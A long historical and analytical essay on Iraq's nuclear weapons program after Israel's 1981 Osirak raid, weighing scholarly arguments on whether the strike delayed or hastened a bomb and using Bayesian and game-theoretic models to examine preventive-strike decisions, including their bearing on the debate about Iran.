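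Nobody can observe an Iraq that kept its reactor, but inspectors learned a great deal about what Iraq did after losing it.

### The program of 1981 to 1991

After the 1991 war, IAEA inspectors entered Iraq with much wider powers than before. Iraq hid most of its secret work at first, but in June and July the inspectors seized parts of enrichment machines, and Iraq admitted it had a large enrichment program.

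*Nuclear* (2004), a chapter of the Iraq Survey Group's Duelfer report, summarizes what that program had done. The report is named after Charles Duelfer, who led the American-run search for banned weapons after the 2003 invasion. Most of the dates below come from that chapter, but the first comes from Jafar's recollections and the date for Project 182 comes from Reiter.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
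| September 1981 | Saddam tells Jafar to build a weapon in secret |
| January 1982 | Iraq's atomic energy commission opens an office for research on enriching uranium |
| 1985 | Work begins on Project 182, a secret plutonium reactor |
| April 1987 | A team under Hussein Kamel begins to study how to start a weapons program |
| August 1987 | One enrichment group leaves Tuwaitha for its own site in Baghdad and takes up centrifuges |
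| Late 1987 | Construction begins on a large enrichment plant at Tarmiya |
| August 1988 | Construction begins at Al Athir, a center for designing and producing weapons; German engineers bring centrifuge designs to Baghdad |
| January 1989 | Most of the program becomes Petrochemical Project 3, a cover name, under Jafar |
| After August 1990 | Iraq begins a crash effort to make one bomb from its reactor fuel |
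| Early 1991 | The war ends the program |

Saddam's decision came within months of the raid, but the program took years to grow. The 1982 office had at most several hundred staff, mostly from the existing atomic energy commission. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Iraq took no serious steps to build up its nuclear infrastructure until near the last year of the war with Iran, which ended in 1988. Iraq had an organized secret effort by January 1982, but for five years it was mainly research on enriching uranium, with little sign of work on the bomb itself.

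### Enriching uranium in secret

Iraq put most of its money into electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS), which sorts uranium atoms by mass. A machine vaporizes a uranium compound, gives the atoms an electric charge and fires them through a strong magnetic field, which bends their path. The radius of the curve is proportional to the square root of an atom's mass, so uranium-235 follows a curve about 0.6 percent tighter than uranium-238 does. After a half-circle one meter in radius, the two kinds of atom land about 13 millimeters apart, in separate collection pockets.

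The United States had enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb this way, then dropped the method because it used so much electricity and labor. The method had advantages for Iraq because the physics was in library books, including the one Jafar had read under house arrest, and because hardly anyone expected a government to revive it.

The other main method was the gas centrifuge, a narrow cylinder that spins at very high speed with uranium hexafluoride gas inside. The heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, drift toward the wall and leave the gas near the center slightly richer in uranium-235. One machine enriches the gas very little, so engineers connect hundreds or thousands in a cascade, each passing its enriched gas to the next. Centrifuges need far less electricity than EMIS and are easier to hide, but the rotors are hard to make. Iraq's progress was slow until the German engineers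 arrived. They and others supplied designs based on the technology of Urenco, a European enrichment company, and several European firms sold Iraq equipment to make the parts.

Iraq also tried gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through porous barriers. Inspectors reported to the United Nations that Iraq worked on this method from 1982 to 1987 and then abandoned it.

None of these methods had produced a useful amount of enriched uranium by early 1991. Iraq was still commissioning the machines at Tarmiya, which had made only micrograms, and it had a single centrifuge running on a test stand. Jafar estimated in 1990 that the 1,000 centrifuges Iraq planned to build would be ready by 1993 or 1994, when it would have enough material for its first bomb. Reiter also cites a forecast by David Albright that the two methods together would have yielded enough for two bombs by 1995 and about three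 a year by 1997. Both forecasts depend on the plants working as planned, which Iraq's record up to then gave little reason to expect.

### Project 182

Losing Osirak did not end Iraq's interest in plutonium. Inspectors told the United Nations that Iraq had secretly made about six grams of it, and they poured cement into the sealed cabinets where the work took place. Six grams is less than a thousandth of the amount the IAEA assumes is needed for one bomb.

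Project 182, which Iraq began in 1985 after France had declined to rebuild Osirak, was much more ambitious. It was a plan for a secret reactor based on NRX, a Canadian design that used natural uranium and heavy water. Such a reactor is much better than Osirak for making plutonium, and India had used a closely related one to make the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. But Iraq never learned to produce heavy water. Its scientists had surveyed the technical literature and made some preliminary measurements, and the IAEA concluded that the reactor had not progressed beyond "theoretical studies". At least one source says that Iraq largely gave up on it in 1988 because EMIS needed the same resources. Inspectors later searched a site in Salah al-Din province for a rumored underground plutonium reactor and told the United Nations that they had found no underground facility of any kind.

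Iraq had planned to salvage pumps, heat exchangers and generators from the wreck of Osirak for Project 182, its secret reactor. Reiter therefore argues that Project 182 would have been harder to build if Israel had left Osirak alone. That is true of the design Iraq chose, but pumps and generators are easier to buy than heavy water.

### The crash effort of 1990

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Saddam ordered his scientists to make one bomb as quickly as possible from the HEU that inspectors were still counting at Tuwaitha. The plan had three main steps:

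1. Recover about 14 kilograms of Soviet uranium, enriched to 80 percent, from reactor fuel.
2. Enrich it to 93 percent in a cascade of some 50 centrifuges, which Iraq had not yet built.
3. Combine it with the roughly 12 kilograms of French uranium that was already at 93 percent.

If nothing was wasted, the second step would have produced about 12 kilograms, for a total of 24. That was close to the IAEA's benchmark of 25 and would probably have been enough for a weapon. Some UN inspectors thought Iraq might have assembled a device by mid-1991. Reiter doubts it, because Iraq still had to learn how to produce uranium hexafluoride, build the centrifuges, and finish designing the bomb.

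The design was far from ready. Iraq was working on an implosion weapon, in which shaped explosives called lenses squeeze the uranium from all sides at once. Its scientists had not fully worked out how to make the lenses, machine the uranium or build the device that releases the first neutrons. Reiter adds that they had no missile guidance system, no way to make the bomb small enough to deliver and no test site. These last problems would have limited Iraq's ability to use a bomb but would not necessarily have stopped it from building one.

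In CNN's *National Terrorism Alert Goes Up; Interview With Saddam's Bomb Maker* (2003), Khidhir Hamza said the scientists thought it was insane to make only one bomb, because testing it would use it up and Iraq could then only drop it on somebody instead. Hamza is unreliable about his own importance, but this reasoning is sound.

The crash effort matters to the argument about the raid because it relied on reactor fuel that the raid had not touched.

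### From 400 people to 7,000

Critics of the raid often say that Iraq's nuclear program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million before the attack to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion after it. Reiter cites Hamza's CNN interview and Jafar's memoir for these figures, without saying which figures come from which source. All four appear in the interview.

Hamza's remarks there do not quite support the comparison. The 400 were the scientists and technologists "running the program" before the raid. The $400 million seems to be what Iraq had invested in the French reactor and the associated Italian plants, though the rush transcript is garbled at that point. The 7,000 people and $10 billion belonged to the secret enrichment program that followed. The figures therefore compare the price of some imported civilian facilities with the total cost of a decade of secret construction, rather than two annual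 budgets or even two weapons programs.

The staff figures are more believable. The Iraq Survey Group put the staff at several hundred in 1982 and several thousand by early 1991, which suggests growth on roughly the scale Hamza described. But most of that growth probably came after 1987, so the raid cannot be the whole explanation. Some later writers have also misapplied the numbers. Patrick Sullivan, director of the Modern War Institute at West Point, writes of a tenfold increase in scientists and money "at Tuwaitha", although the big new plants were at Tarmiya, Al Athir and other sites.

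A larger program also does not mean Iraq was closer to a bomb. Enrichment by EMIS takes enormous amounts of equipment and labor, so a government that switched to it from a reactor would need many more people even if its determination had not changed. Hamza, however, said in the interview that Israel had removed the immediate threat but created a much larger one in the long run.

### Tamsett's case for a delay

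Reiter calls Jeremy Tamsett's 2004 article the best-argued defense of the claim that the raid delayed a bomb. As he presents it, Tamsett reasoned as follows:

1. Osirak could have produced large amounts of plutonium.
2. By destroying it, Israel forced Iraq to enrich uranium instead, which raised problems of supply, science and engineering that Iraq could not overcome.
3. Enrichment also used up money and people that Iraq could have spent on secret plutonium reactors.
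4. The raid drew the world's attention to Iraq and made sensitive equipment harder to buy.
5. Iraq therefore had no bomb in 1991.

The argument holds only if Osirak was a real source of plutonium, but Tamsett's figure of 25 kilograms a year was far too high. Iraq would also have had to get the plutonium past the inspectors and French technicians, or keep the reactor running after expelling them. Unless Iraq could have done one of these, destroying the reactor did not deprive it of a working route to a bomb.

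The point about secret reactors is weaker still. Project 182 was a response to losing Osirak, so Iraq would have had less reason to start building another reactor in 1985 if it had still had the French one. It would also have faced the same trouble with heavy water. Tamsett might answer that experience at Osirak would have made Iraqi engineers better at building reactors. That is plausible, but it is hard to see how they could have built one and made a bomb with its plutonium by 1991.

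Iraq's purchases do not suggest that suppliers became very cautious, either. During the 1980s it bought specialized cameras and X-ray equipment for studying explosions, a Yugoslav-built EMIS facility, and German centrifuge technology. Tamsett's claim that enrichment was difficult is better supported. After almost a decade of work, Iraq had produced only micrograms of enriched uranium.

The last step of his argument depends on when Saddam chose to invade Kuwait. Iraq had no bomb in 1991 partly because that invasion brought on a war. Ramberg, in his article for the Arms Control Association, thinks Iraq might otherwise have had a bomb by the mid-1990s, and Fields says the mid-to-late 1990s. If Saddam had waited a few years before invading, the same enrichment program might have looked like proof that the raid had failed. Pollack's argument has the same problem. Even if the raid did gain a few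 years, they proved decisive only because of a war that nobody in Begin's cabinet could have foreseen.

### Reiter, Betts and the case for acceleration

Reiter argues that without the raid, Iraq would have tried to make plutonium at Osirak, and inspectors or French technicians would have noticed. France would then have stopped supplying fuel, leaving Iraq with little or no plutonium. He thinks Iraq might eventually have turned to secret enrichment, but later than it actually did. Even with enough fissile material, it would not have had a working weapon design by 1991.

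Reiter also argues that the raid made matters worse by strengthening Saddam's determination, leading to Jafar's release and moving the work out of the inspectors' sight. Iraq stayed in the NPT and let the IAEA confirm that the reactor was in ruins, which made the danger seem over. Scott Ritter, a former inspector whom Reiter cites, says that the Soviet KGB taught the Iraqis to scatter their plants, hide sources of heat and build walls that would blow out in an explosion and leave the rest of the building standing.

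The political scientist Richard Betts reached a similar but more cautious view in *The Osirak Fallacy* (2006), writing that the attack "may actually have accelerated" the program. The paper also points to the much heavier bombing of 1991, which destroyed the nuclear sites the coalition knew about and left inspectors to discover the rest. The Iraq Survey Group confirmed that the coalition neither found nor attacked the centrifuge sites at Rashidiya and Al Furat. If Iraq scattered and hid its plants because of the Osirak raid, that raid made later ones less effective.

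Reiter's argument is convincing about plutonium but less so about enrichment, because he largely assumes that Iraq would have tried secret enrichment only after failing at Osirak. Iraq could have pursued both at once. During the 1980s it kept its Soviet reactor at Tuwaitha under inspection while it secretly enriched uranium, and an intact Osirak would have given it even better cover. A year before the raid, Barzan had also asked Jafar to work toward a weapon, and Jafar had begun by reading about enrichment. A secret enrichment program might therefore have started in 1983 or 1984 even without the raid, in which case the raid would have hastened it by only two or three years.

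He also has to assume that France would have acted on evidence of cheating. It had promised to, and it did refuse to rebuild the reactor even though Saudi Arabia had agreed to help pay. But cutting off a customer mid-contract, on evidence Iraq would certainly have disputed, is harder than declining a new order.

### Braut-Hegghammer's mixed verdict

Braut-Hegghammer found that the raid set off a new secret program but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. She concluded that Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability ten years later, despite "gross inefficiencies", and that such attacks can increase the long-term risk.

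In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, an October 2011 Belfer Center policy brief, she argued that Iraq wanted Osirak for the know-how it would need if it later obtained a bigger reactor free of inspections. She did not think Iraq intended to make plutonium for weapons at Osirak itself. This explains why Iraq wanted a reactor so poorly suited to making bombs, and fits its 1981 talks with an Italian company about a reactor more than twenty times as powerful. On this account Osirak was part of a hedge, and by destroying it Israel removed a place to train for a weapons effort that might have come much later.

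Her conclusion that the raid raised the long-term risk assumes that the earlier drift would have continued if Israel had not attacked. That may be too optimistic, because Saddam had wanted a bomb since at least 1978 and the war with Iran gave him more reasons to want one. But in the three years before the raid he had not set up an organization to build one, even though he had money, scientists and French help. Her argument requires only that the drift would have lasted long enough for the raid to have brought the program forward.

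Her word "threshold" may also overstate how close Iraq was to a bomb by 1991. It had trained people, large buildings and a partly finished weapon design, but almost no enriched uranium of its own. By Jafar's forecast it was still two or three years from its first bomb, though much closer than in 1981.

Switching from plutonium to uranium enrichment may have delayed Iraq less than it seems. A reactor is an easier route to a bomb for a government that can run it as it likes, but Iraq could not do that at Osirak, with its foreign technicians and cameras. A secret enrichment plant was harder to build but much easier to misuse. Lewis wrote in 2005 that anyone who says the raid slowed Iraq down has to judge whether a plutonium reactor under safeguards was more dangerous than a secret enrichment program, and that of the two he preferred the reactor.

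### The effect on Iraq's suppliers

The raid may have delayed Iraq by cutting it off from the countries it depended on, which is a better defense of the attack than the claim that Osirak was about to produce a bomb. Daragahi reports that the raid and the war with Iran together ended Iraq's cooperation with European nuclear companies. France never rebuilt the reactor, and Iraq lost both the supervised training it would have had there through the 1980s and the prospect of larger reactors. Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief allows for this kind of effect, saying that countries with little nuclear infrastructure may struggle to find new suppliers after an attack.

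The defense is stronger still if it includes the French fuel. Iraq's contract would eventually have let it hold about 24 kilograms of HEU for Osirak at any one time, twice what it had. With that much in August 1990, Saddam's scientists might have had enough 93 percent enriched uranium for a bomb without building any centrifuges, which would have removed one of the biggest obstacles to the crash effort.

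This scenario is the most plausible way an undamaged Osirak could have given Iraq a bomb in the early 1990s, but it gets less attention than plutonium in the debate about the raid. It would have required France to keep supplying HEU instead of switching to Caramel. Much of the fuel would have been highly radioactive after months in the reactor, and some of the uranium-235 would have been used up. The scientists would still have lacked a finished weapon design, and they would have had little time to complete one, because the coalition began bombing only five months after the invasion of Kuwait.

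However, the raid pushed Iraq toward suppliers who were harder to watch. The French and Italian governments knew what they were selling, and American diplomats could press them about it. Iraq later got its centrifuge designs from individual German engineers, whom neither inspectors nor diplomats were in a position to supervise. The raid made it harder for Iraq to buy a reactor openly but did not stop it from buying enrichment technology in secret.

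### The raid or the war with Iran

Iraq had been at war with Iran for less than nine months when Israel attacked, so anything that changed afterward could be an effect of the war. The Iraq Survey Group says in one passage that the raid, together with Iraq's failure to replace the reactor, compelled Iraq to pursue secret enrichment. In another, it dates the start of formal enrichment work to "not long after the start" of the war.

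The evidence suggests that the raid, more than the war, drove Saddam's decision. Jafar says that Saddam spoke in September 1981 about Israel's attack and the need to deter Israel, and that he volunteered because of the bombing. If the war had been the main cause, Saddam would probably have freed his best physicist when it began in September 1980. Instead he left Jafar in custody for another year, although Barzan had already asked Jafar to work on a weapon.

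But Iraq might well have started a secret program because of Iran alone, even if Israel had not bombed its reactor. Reiter writes that the Iranian revolution of 1979 increased Iraq's interest in a bomb, and after 1991 Saddam was still saying that he would develop whatever weapons he needed against Iran. By 1982 Iranian forces were on the offensive, and Iraq was fighting a country with about three times its population.

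The war with Iran probably explains the enrichment program's slow start better than the Israeli raid does. Iraq spent years struggling to avoid defeat, and the war took money, engineers and Saddam's attention. Iraq's biggest nuclear construction projects began as the war was ending. Kamel's rise also helps explain the timing, since he could get resources that the atomic energy commission could not.

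Even without the Israeli raid, the war with Iran might have kept Osirak from operating undisturbed for ten years. Iranian jets had already bombed Tuwaitha once, and most of the foreign technicians had left for a time. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* notes that Iraq attacked Iran's unfinished power reactor at Bushehr in March 1984 and several more times before the war ended. Iran would have had strong reason to retaliate by attacking Osirak again, and if it had succeeded, Iraq could have lost the reactor a few years later anyway.

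### What the later program can prove

Iraq's later work does not establish what it was doing before June 1981, though both sides sometimes use it that way. Critics of the raid reason that because the big secret program came afterward, there was none before, while defenders reason that because Iraq later tried to build a bomb, Osirak must have been meant for one.

The growth of Iraq's weapons program after 1981 is weak evidence that no program existed before the raid. Suppose Iraq had assigned twenty people to a secret plan to misuse Osirak in 1981. After losing the reactor, it would have had to find another route, recruit more scientists and build new plants, and the visible record from 1982 onward would look much as it does now. Evidence against an earlier program has to come from the earlier period. That evidence is fairly good, and includes Barzan's attempts to recruit prisoners and the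 lack of any known budget or weapons team.

The defenders' inference fails for a similar reason. Governments change their plans, and an air raid is one of the most likely causes. Kamel's weapon team began work six years after the attack, and the main plants used technology unrelated to Osirak. Project 182 is more relevant because it shows that Iraq wanted a secret source of plutonium by 1985. But it was a different kind of reactor, which Iraq meant to hide from inspectors. If anything, that suggests that Iraqi scientists understood Osirak's flaws as a source of bomb material.

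The Duelfer report also leaves open whether Osirak was meant for weapons. It says that in the 1970s Saddam sponsored the purchase of foreign facilities "with which to support a nuclear weapons program", which sounds like a statement of purpose, but the next paragraph says only that the facilities could have allowed Iraq to attempt to produce plutonium. Neither passage identifies an order to use Osirak for weapons. Iraq's later efforts to build a bomb make it more likely that Saddam had wanted one all along, but his own recordings are much better evidence of that.

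### Other attacks on nuclear sites

Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons, most of them during wars. Allied bombing of a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway in November 1943 set production back by only a few months, and in 1991 many American bombs missed their targets in Iraq. Surprise attacks in peacetime seem to have gained somewhat more time, but not much. They have worked best when the target country was far from having a bomb, which is also when they are hardest to justify as self-defense.

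Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief suggests the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target's nuclear program is. A country with very little nuclear infrastructure may find it too expensive to start again. One that can already produce bomb material may rebuild quickly and be more determined to make a weapon. For countries in between, like Iraq, an attack can have either effect. Ramberg makes a similar exception for Syria, whose North Korean-designed reactor Israel destroyed in 2007. He thinks an attack can end a nuclear program if the country lacks the scientists to rebuild.

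These comparisons are a reason not to expect the same result everywhere, but they rest on very few cases. Fuhrmann lists only two raids that came without warning in peacetime, Osirak and the one in Syria, so any general finding about such attacks depends heavily on how a scholar classifies Osirak. Fuhrmann also found that governments mostly strike authoritarian rivals they have fought before, so the targets are not a random sample. Iraq and Syria each had one vital building that a few aircraft could destroy, so the results of those raids are weak evidence of what a raid would achieve against a country with many protected sites.

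### How the dispute has shaped the debate about Iran

The dispute over Osirak was already part of the debate about Iran twenty years before the strikes of June 2025. Arms Control Wonk's *Bombing Iran's bomb*, a collection of posts on whether air strikes would stop Iran, starts with Lewis's 2005 article on the raid. On the other side, Amos Yadlin, who flew in the raid and later led Israeli military intelligence, argued for attacking Iran in a newspaper article. He wrote that the Iraqi and Syrian programs "were never fully resumed" after Israel bombed them. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* called this deeply misleading at best. Yadlin's statement is defensible for plutonium, since Iraq never got another large reactor, but not for Iraq's overall effort to build a bomb, which became much larger.

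In *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran’s nuclear programme*, Messmer (2024) presented the raid as a warning about miscalculation. The think tank Chatham House updated the article on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began its attack on Iran. Sullivan had made a related argument before the attack, while American and Iranian officials were holding talks in Oman. He called the Osirak raid an operational success that could count as a strategic failure, and urged governments to weigh the long-term harm before attempting a similar strike.

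After the June strikes, Fields contrasted this scholarship with the raid's popular reputation. He quoted former president Bill Clinton as saying the attack was "a really good thing" because it had stopped Saddam. Fields warned that bombing might make a weapon more attractive to Iran, as he believes it did to Iraq. The main arguments on both sides had been in print for years when the United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026.

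Several of these writers acknowledge that the comparison with Iran has limits. Ramberg noted that Iran's program was far more advanced than Iraq's had been even at its peak in 1991. Betts wrote that an air strike on a single reactor was no model for a campaign against many hidden and protected sites. The 1981 raid cannot show whether bombing would delay or hasten an Iranian weapon, especially since scholars still disagree about which it did in Iraq.

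## How to decide on a strike when the evidence of intent is ambiguous

In 1980 Israeli ministers had a list of suspicious Iraqi purchases but no known direct proof of a weapons program. Probability theory shows how much such evidence should change anyone's mind, and what else a government has to estimate before deciding whether to bomb. The numbers in the worked examples are illustrative, not estimates for Iraq.

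### Why dual-use purchases prove so little

Suppose a government thinks there is an even chance that a rival has a weapons program, and then learns that the rival has bought a large research reactor. A country with a program would buy one with probability 0.9. A country without a program would buy one with probability 0.6, because reactors are also useful for research and for hedging. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a program:

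(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6

The purchase raises the probability of a weapons program only from 50 to 60 percent, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Suppose the government then finds a sign that is six times as likely if there is a program as if there isn't, such as an authentic order to design a warhead. Multiplying the odds by six gives 9 to 1, or a probability of 90 percent.

Splitting the "no program" case in two shows that the reactor is weak evidence mainly because of hedging:

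| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of buying the reactor | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons program | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| Hedging | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 |
| Civilian research only | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.10 |

The purchase makes purely civilian research much less likely, but a program is still exactly twice as likely as hedging, as it was before.

A long list of purchases is weaker evidence of a weapons program than it seems. Four independent signs, each 1.5 times as likely with a program as without one, would together multiply the odds of a program by about five. But Iraq's reactor, hot cells and yellowcake were not independent, because a single ambition to master nuclear technology could explain all three. Once an analyst has allowed for that ambition, each further purchase adds little evidence.

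A search that finds nothing can also be evidence. Suppose spies would have an even chance of finding an order or budget if a weapons program existed, and would find nothing if it didn't. A government that thought a program 60 percent likely should lower its estimate to 43 percent after the search finds nothing. Israel's intercepts contained no known order for a weapon, but this should have reassured ministers only if the interceptors were listening where such an order would have appeared.

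### When a strike lowers the danger

Even a correct estimate of the probability of a program, *p*, does not settle whether to attack. A strike may set back a program that exists, but it may also provoke one that does not. Let *d* be the amount by which a strike cuts the chance of an eventual bomb if there is a program, and *t* the amount by which it raises that chance if there is none. The strike lowers the overall danger only if

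*p* × *d* > (1 − *p*) × *t*

Suppose *d* is 0.3 and *t* is 0.5. After the reactor purchase, *p* is 0.6 and the two sides are 0.18 and 0.20, so a strike would make a bomb slightly more likely. After the stronger sign, *p* is 0.9 and the two sides are 0.27 and 0.05, so a strike would cut the chance of a bomb by 22 percentage points. The break-even probability is *t* / (*d* + *t*), or 0.625. If a strike could achieve only a third as much against a real program, *d* would be 0.1 and the government would need to be 83 percent sure that the program was real.

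Much of the historical argument about Osirak is about the sizes of *d* and *t*. Braut-Hegghammer's finding that the raid triggered a covert program implies a substantial *t*, while Tamsett's defense of the raid implies a large *d*. If Reiter is right that bombing would have hastened even an existing program, *d* is negative, and even certainty about Iraq's intentions could not have justified the raid as a way to prevent a bomb.

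### Costs, waiting and a closing window

Striking also has costs of its own, including deaths, retaliation and diplomatic isolation. If *V* is the harm a rival's bomb would do and *C* is the cost of striking, the condition becomes

[*p* × *d* − (1 − *p*) × *t*] × *V* > *C*

Fear of backlash has stopped several attacks. Fuhrmann reports that India held back from bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s partly because its officials expected international condemnation. In 2007, Israeli Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked George W. Bush to destroy Syria's reactor. Bush thought the bombing itself would be easy but refused because attacking a sovereign country without warning or a public justification would cause "severe blowback".

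The value of waiting can be calculated in the same way. Suppose the government is 60 percent sure there is a program and expects a revealing sign to appear within a year with probability 0.6 if there is one and 0.1 if there is not. The overall chance of seeing the sign is 40 percent. If it appears, the government becomes 90 percent sure and can strike, cutting the danger by 22 points. If it does not, the government's estimate falls to 40 percent and it should hold off. Waiting therefore cuts the danger by about 9 points on average, whereas striking at once would slightly increase it. Even if the rival used the year to disperse its equipment, so that *d* fell from 0.3 to 0.2, waiting would still cut the danger by about 5 points.

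This calculation assumes that the government can still strike later. Israel believed it could not, because of the danger of bombing a fueled reactor. Losing the chance to strike later is a good reason to stop waiting only if a strike already passes the test. At 60 percent, with these numbers, a strike fails the test, so a government should not carry it out even if it will not get another chance.

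Domestic politics can limit the time available for a strike. *Radical Responses to Radical Regimes* (1995), a US National Defense University paper, says Begin struck when he did because he feared losing the election and doubted that his opponents would be tough enough to act in time. If he was right about them, Israel was about to lose its chance to strike, but the election had no bearing on how likely Iraq was to build a bomb.

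A worried government can also improve the evidence through measures short of war. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining power that is unsure whether a rising one is hostile. In the model, the declining power hedges through limited containment, which reduces what a hostile rival can gain by pretending to cooperate. Cooperation then becomes a more believable sign of good intentions. French control of Osirak's fuel might have worked somewhat like this if Iraq had accepted tight limits for years.

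### A bomb builder that knows it is being watched

Bayes' rule treats the rival's behavior as a fixed fact to discover. A real rival may choose what to build partly by guessing what its enemy can see and how it will react. Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder*, analyze this as a game between a possible builder and a possible attacker. "Having the bomb" in their game includes being within a year or two of it. The game runs as follows:

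1. The builder secretly decides whether to build. If it does not build, it may open its facilities and prove it.
2. If it opens them, the attacker leaves it alone and the game ends.
3. Otherwise the attacker's intelligence system reports "bomb" or "no bomb". Both sides know how often the system is right.
4. The attacker decides whether to strike.

The attacker does not know whether the builder would rather open up to inspection than be attacked. Some builders would, but others would rather be bombed, perhaps because showing weakness would endanger their rule.

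In the paper's numerical example, the builder has a 90 percent chance of being the high-cost type, and the intelligence is right 80 percent of the time. The builder's payoff is 1 for having a bomb and not being attacked, 0.15 for having no bomb and not being attacked, 0.1 for being attacked without a bomb, and 0 for losing a bomb to an attack. The attacker's payoff is 1 for a peaceful rival without a bomb, 0.7 for destroying a real bomb, 0.2 for bombing a rival that has none, and 0 for leaving a bomb in place.

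In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy, the low-cost type opens up and the high-cost type builds 82 percent of the time. The attacker always strikes after a "bomb" report and strikes 37.5 percent of the time after a "no bomb" report, even when that report is true.

Striking after a "no bomb" report can be rational. A state that refuses inspections is probably building a bomb, and one report in five is wrong, so a "no bomb" report still leaves a 53 percent chance that the bomb exists. With these payoffs, that is exactly the probability at which the attacker does equally well by striking or holding back. Occasional strikes after such reports also keep the high-cost type from always building, which would otherwise be its best choice.

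The paper's main result is that better intelligence makes the attacker more cautious. The right-hand column below applies the paper's formulas to the same example with accuracy raised to 90 percent.

| | 80 percent accurate | 90 percent accurate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low-cost type opens its facilities | Yes | No |
| Chance that the builder builds | 74% | 11% |
| Chance of a strike after "bomb" | 100% | 95% |
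| Chance of a strike after "no bomb" | 37.5% | 0% |
| Overall chance of a strike | 73% | 18% |

When intelligence is accurate, the builder rarely risks building, so many "bomb" reports are false alarms and the attacker has reason to doubt them. The low-cost type stops opening up because it can rely on its enemy's spies to clear it. Both sides are better off, and Jelnov and colleagues point out that a builder could even gain by leaking information to its enemy. But when intelligence is poor, small improvements make building more likely, because the attacker puts more trust in "no bomb" reports, which makes a builder that goes undetected safer.

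The 37.5 percent figure applies only when a high-cost builder has chosen not to build and the intelligence has correctly reported this. The full sequence, including the attack, occurs in about 5 percent of games. The attacker also strikes after "no bomb" reports only if missing the chance to build bothers the builder more than being caught does. If the builder cares more about avoiding an attack, the attacker never strikes after such a report, however poor its intelligence.

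The game fits the paper's main case, the 2003 invasion of Iraq, better than it fits Osirak. The question in 1981 was what Iraq would do later, which no inspection could answer, whereas full inspection could in principle have shown whether Iraq had banned weapons in 2003. The game also has no later rounds in which a bombed country might start a program, so it leaves out *t*, the number that the argument about Osirak largely depends on.

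### Striking a program whose progress is hidden

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) traces preventive war to the difficulty of observing military investments. If everyone could see a decision to build a bomb, the threat of attack would deter it and there would be peace. When a government might build one in secret and reveal it only once it is finished, its enemy may strike without conclusive evidence. Jelnov and colleagues start from a similar problem but add doubt about what the builder wants. In their game, a government could refuse inspection because it has a bomb to hide or because it cannot bear the humiliation.

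*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) models how the decision to strike changes over time. In the model, one government must master two stages to build a bomb, with some chance of success in each period. Its rival only sometimes learns which stage the program has reached. If the shift in power from a bomb would be large compared with the costs of war, the rival does best to tolerate an early program and attack once it learns that the second stage has begun. If it goes long enough without news, it may attack on suspicion alone, and some of those wars will be mistakes.

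As time passes without a bomb, an observer's suspicion that a rival's program is advanced may level off well short of certainty. Suppose the rival has a 20 percent chance of completing the first stage in each period and a 50 percent chance of completing the second. After a long time with no sign of a bomb, the observer should estimate only about a 25 percent chance that the program has reached the second stage, because a program at that stage would probably have produced a bomb already. If the second stage is the harder one, the estimate climbs toward 100 percent, since the program may well be stuck there.

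Better monitoring generally reduces mistaken wars in this model, as in the one by Jelnov and colleagues. But it can also make a bomb more likely, because an observer who learns that a program is still at an early stage will wait, which gives the program more time to succeed before anyone looks again.

Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* summarizes a test of the theory on peacetime data. The likelihood of a preventive attack was about 6 percent when estimates put a program less than four years from success, and 1.9 percent when they put it further away. Serious consideration of an attack was over fourteen times more likely in the first group. The pattern supports the theory, but attacks are so rare that reclassifying a few cases could change the percentages substantially.

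Osirak is one of the awkward cases for Bas and Coe's theory. They place Iraq's program of 1973 to 1981 in the first stage because it had not finished a suitable reactor, and they assume that no potential attacker thought it was close to success. But some Israeli forecasts put an Iraqi bomb only a year or two away. If Israel's leaders believed those forecasts, which were wrong, their decision to strike fits the theory better than Bas and Coe's classification suggests. The model also lets the attacker strike at the same cost at any time before the bomb exists, so it cannot represent Israel's fear that the reactor would be out of reach once it started running.

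### How leaders read an enemy's intentions

The intelligence system in the 2017 game has a known error rate, but real governments rely on people who choose what to look at. Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, used some 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged Soviet intentions and how Britain judged Nazi Germany's before the Second World War. The article tests whether observers go by the adversary's behavior, its military capabilities, or whatever their own biases and organizations lead them to notice. It found strong support for the third explanation, which it calls selective attention, and mixed support for the other two.

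Many theories of international politics predict that governments will rely on costly signals, actions that a bluffer would be unwilling to take. Yarhi-Milo found that policymakers sometimes ignored such signals and gave more weight to vivid information that a bluffer could easily have produced. Their own theories, expectations and needs shaped how they interpreted it. Yarhi-Milo argued in Debenedetti's *Q&A* (2016), an interview in Princeton's alumni magazine, that leaders rely heavily on meeting each other in person and often ignore their own experts.

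Begin had no such meetings with Saddam, but he too gave vivid evidence more weight than his military intelligence chief's advice. Her three cases all concern great powers and she did not study the raid, so the resemblance is suggestive at most. Vivid evidence also does not always mislead, since Begin turned out to be broadly right about what Saddam wanted.

The political scientist Robert Jervis, in writing on Iran quoted by Jelnov and colleagues, said a government must understand "not only what the other side has done but also why it did so". The motive matters because the same reactor could be preparation for attacking a neighbor or a precaution against being attacked.

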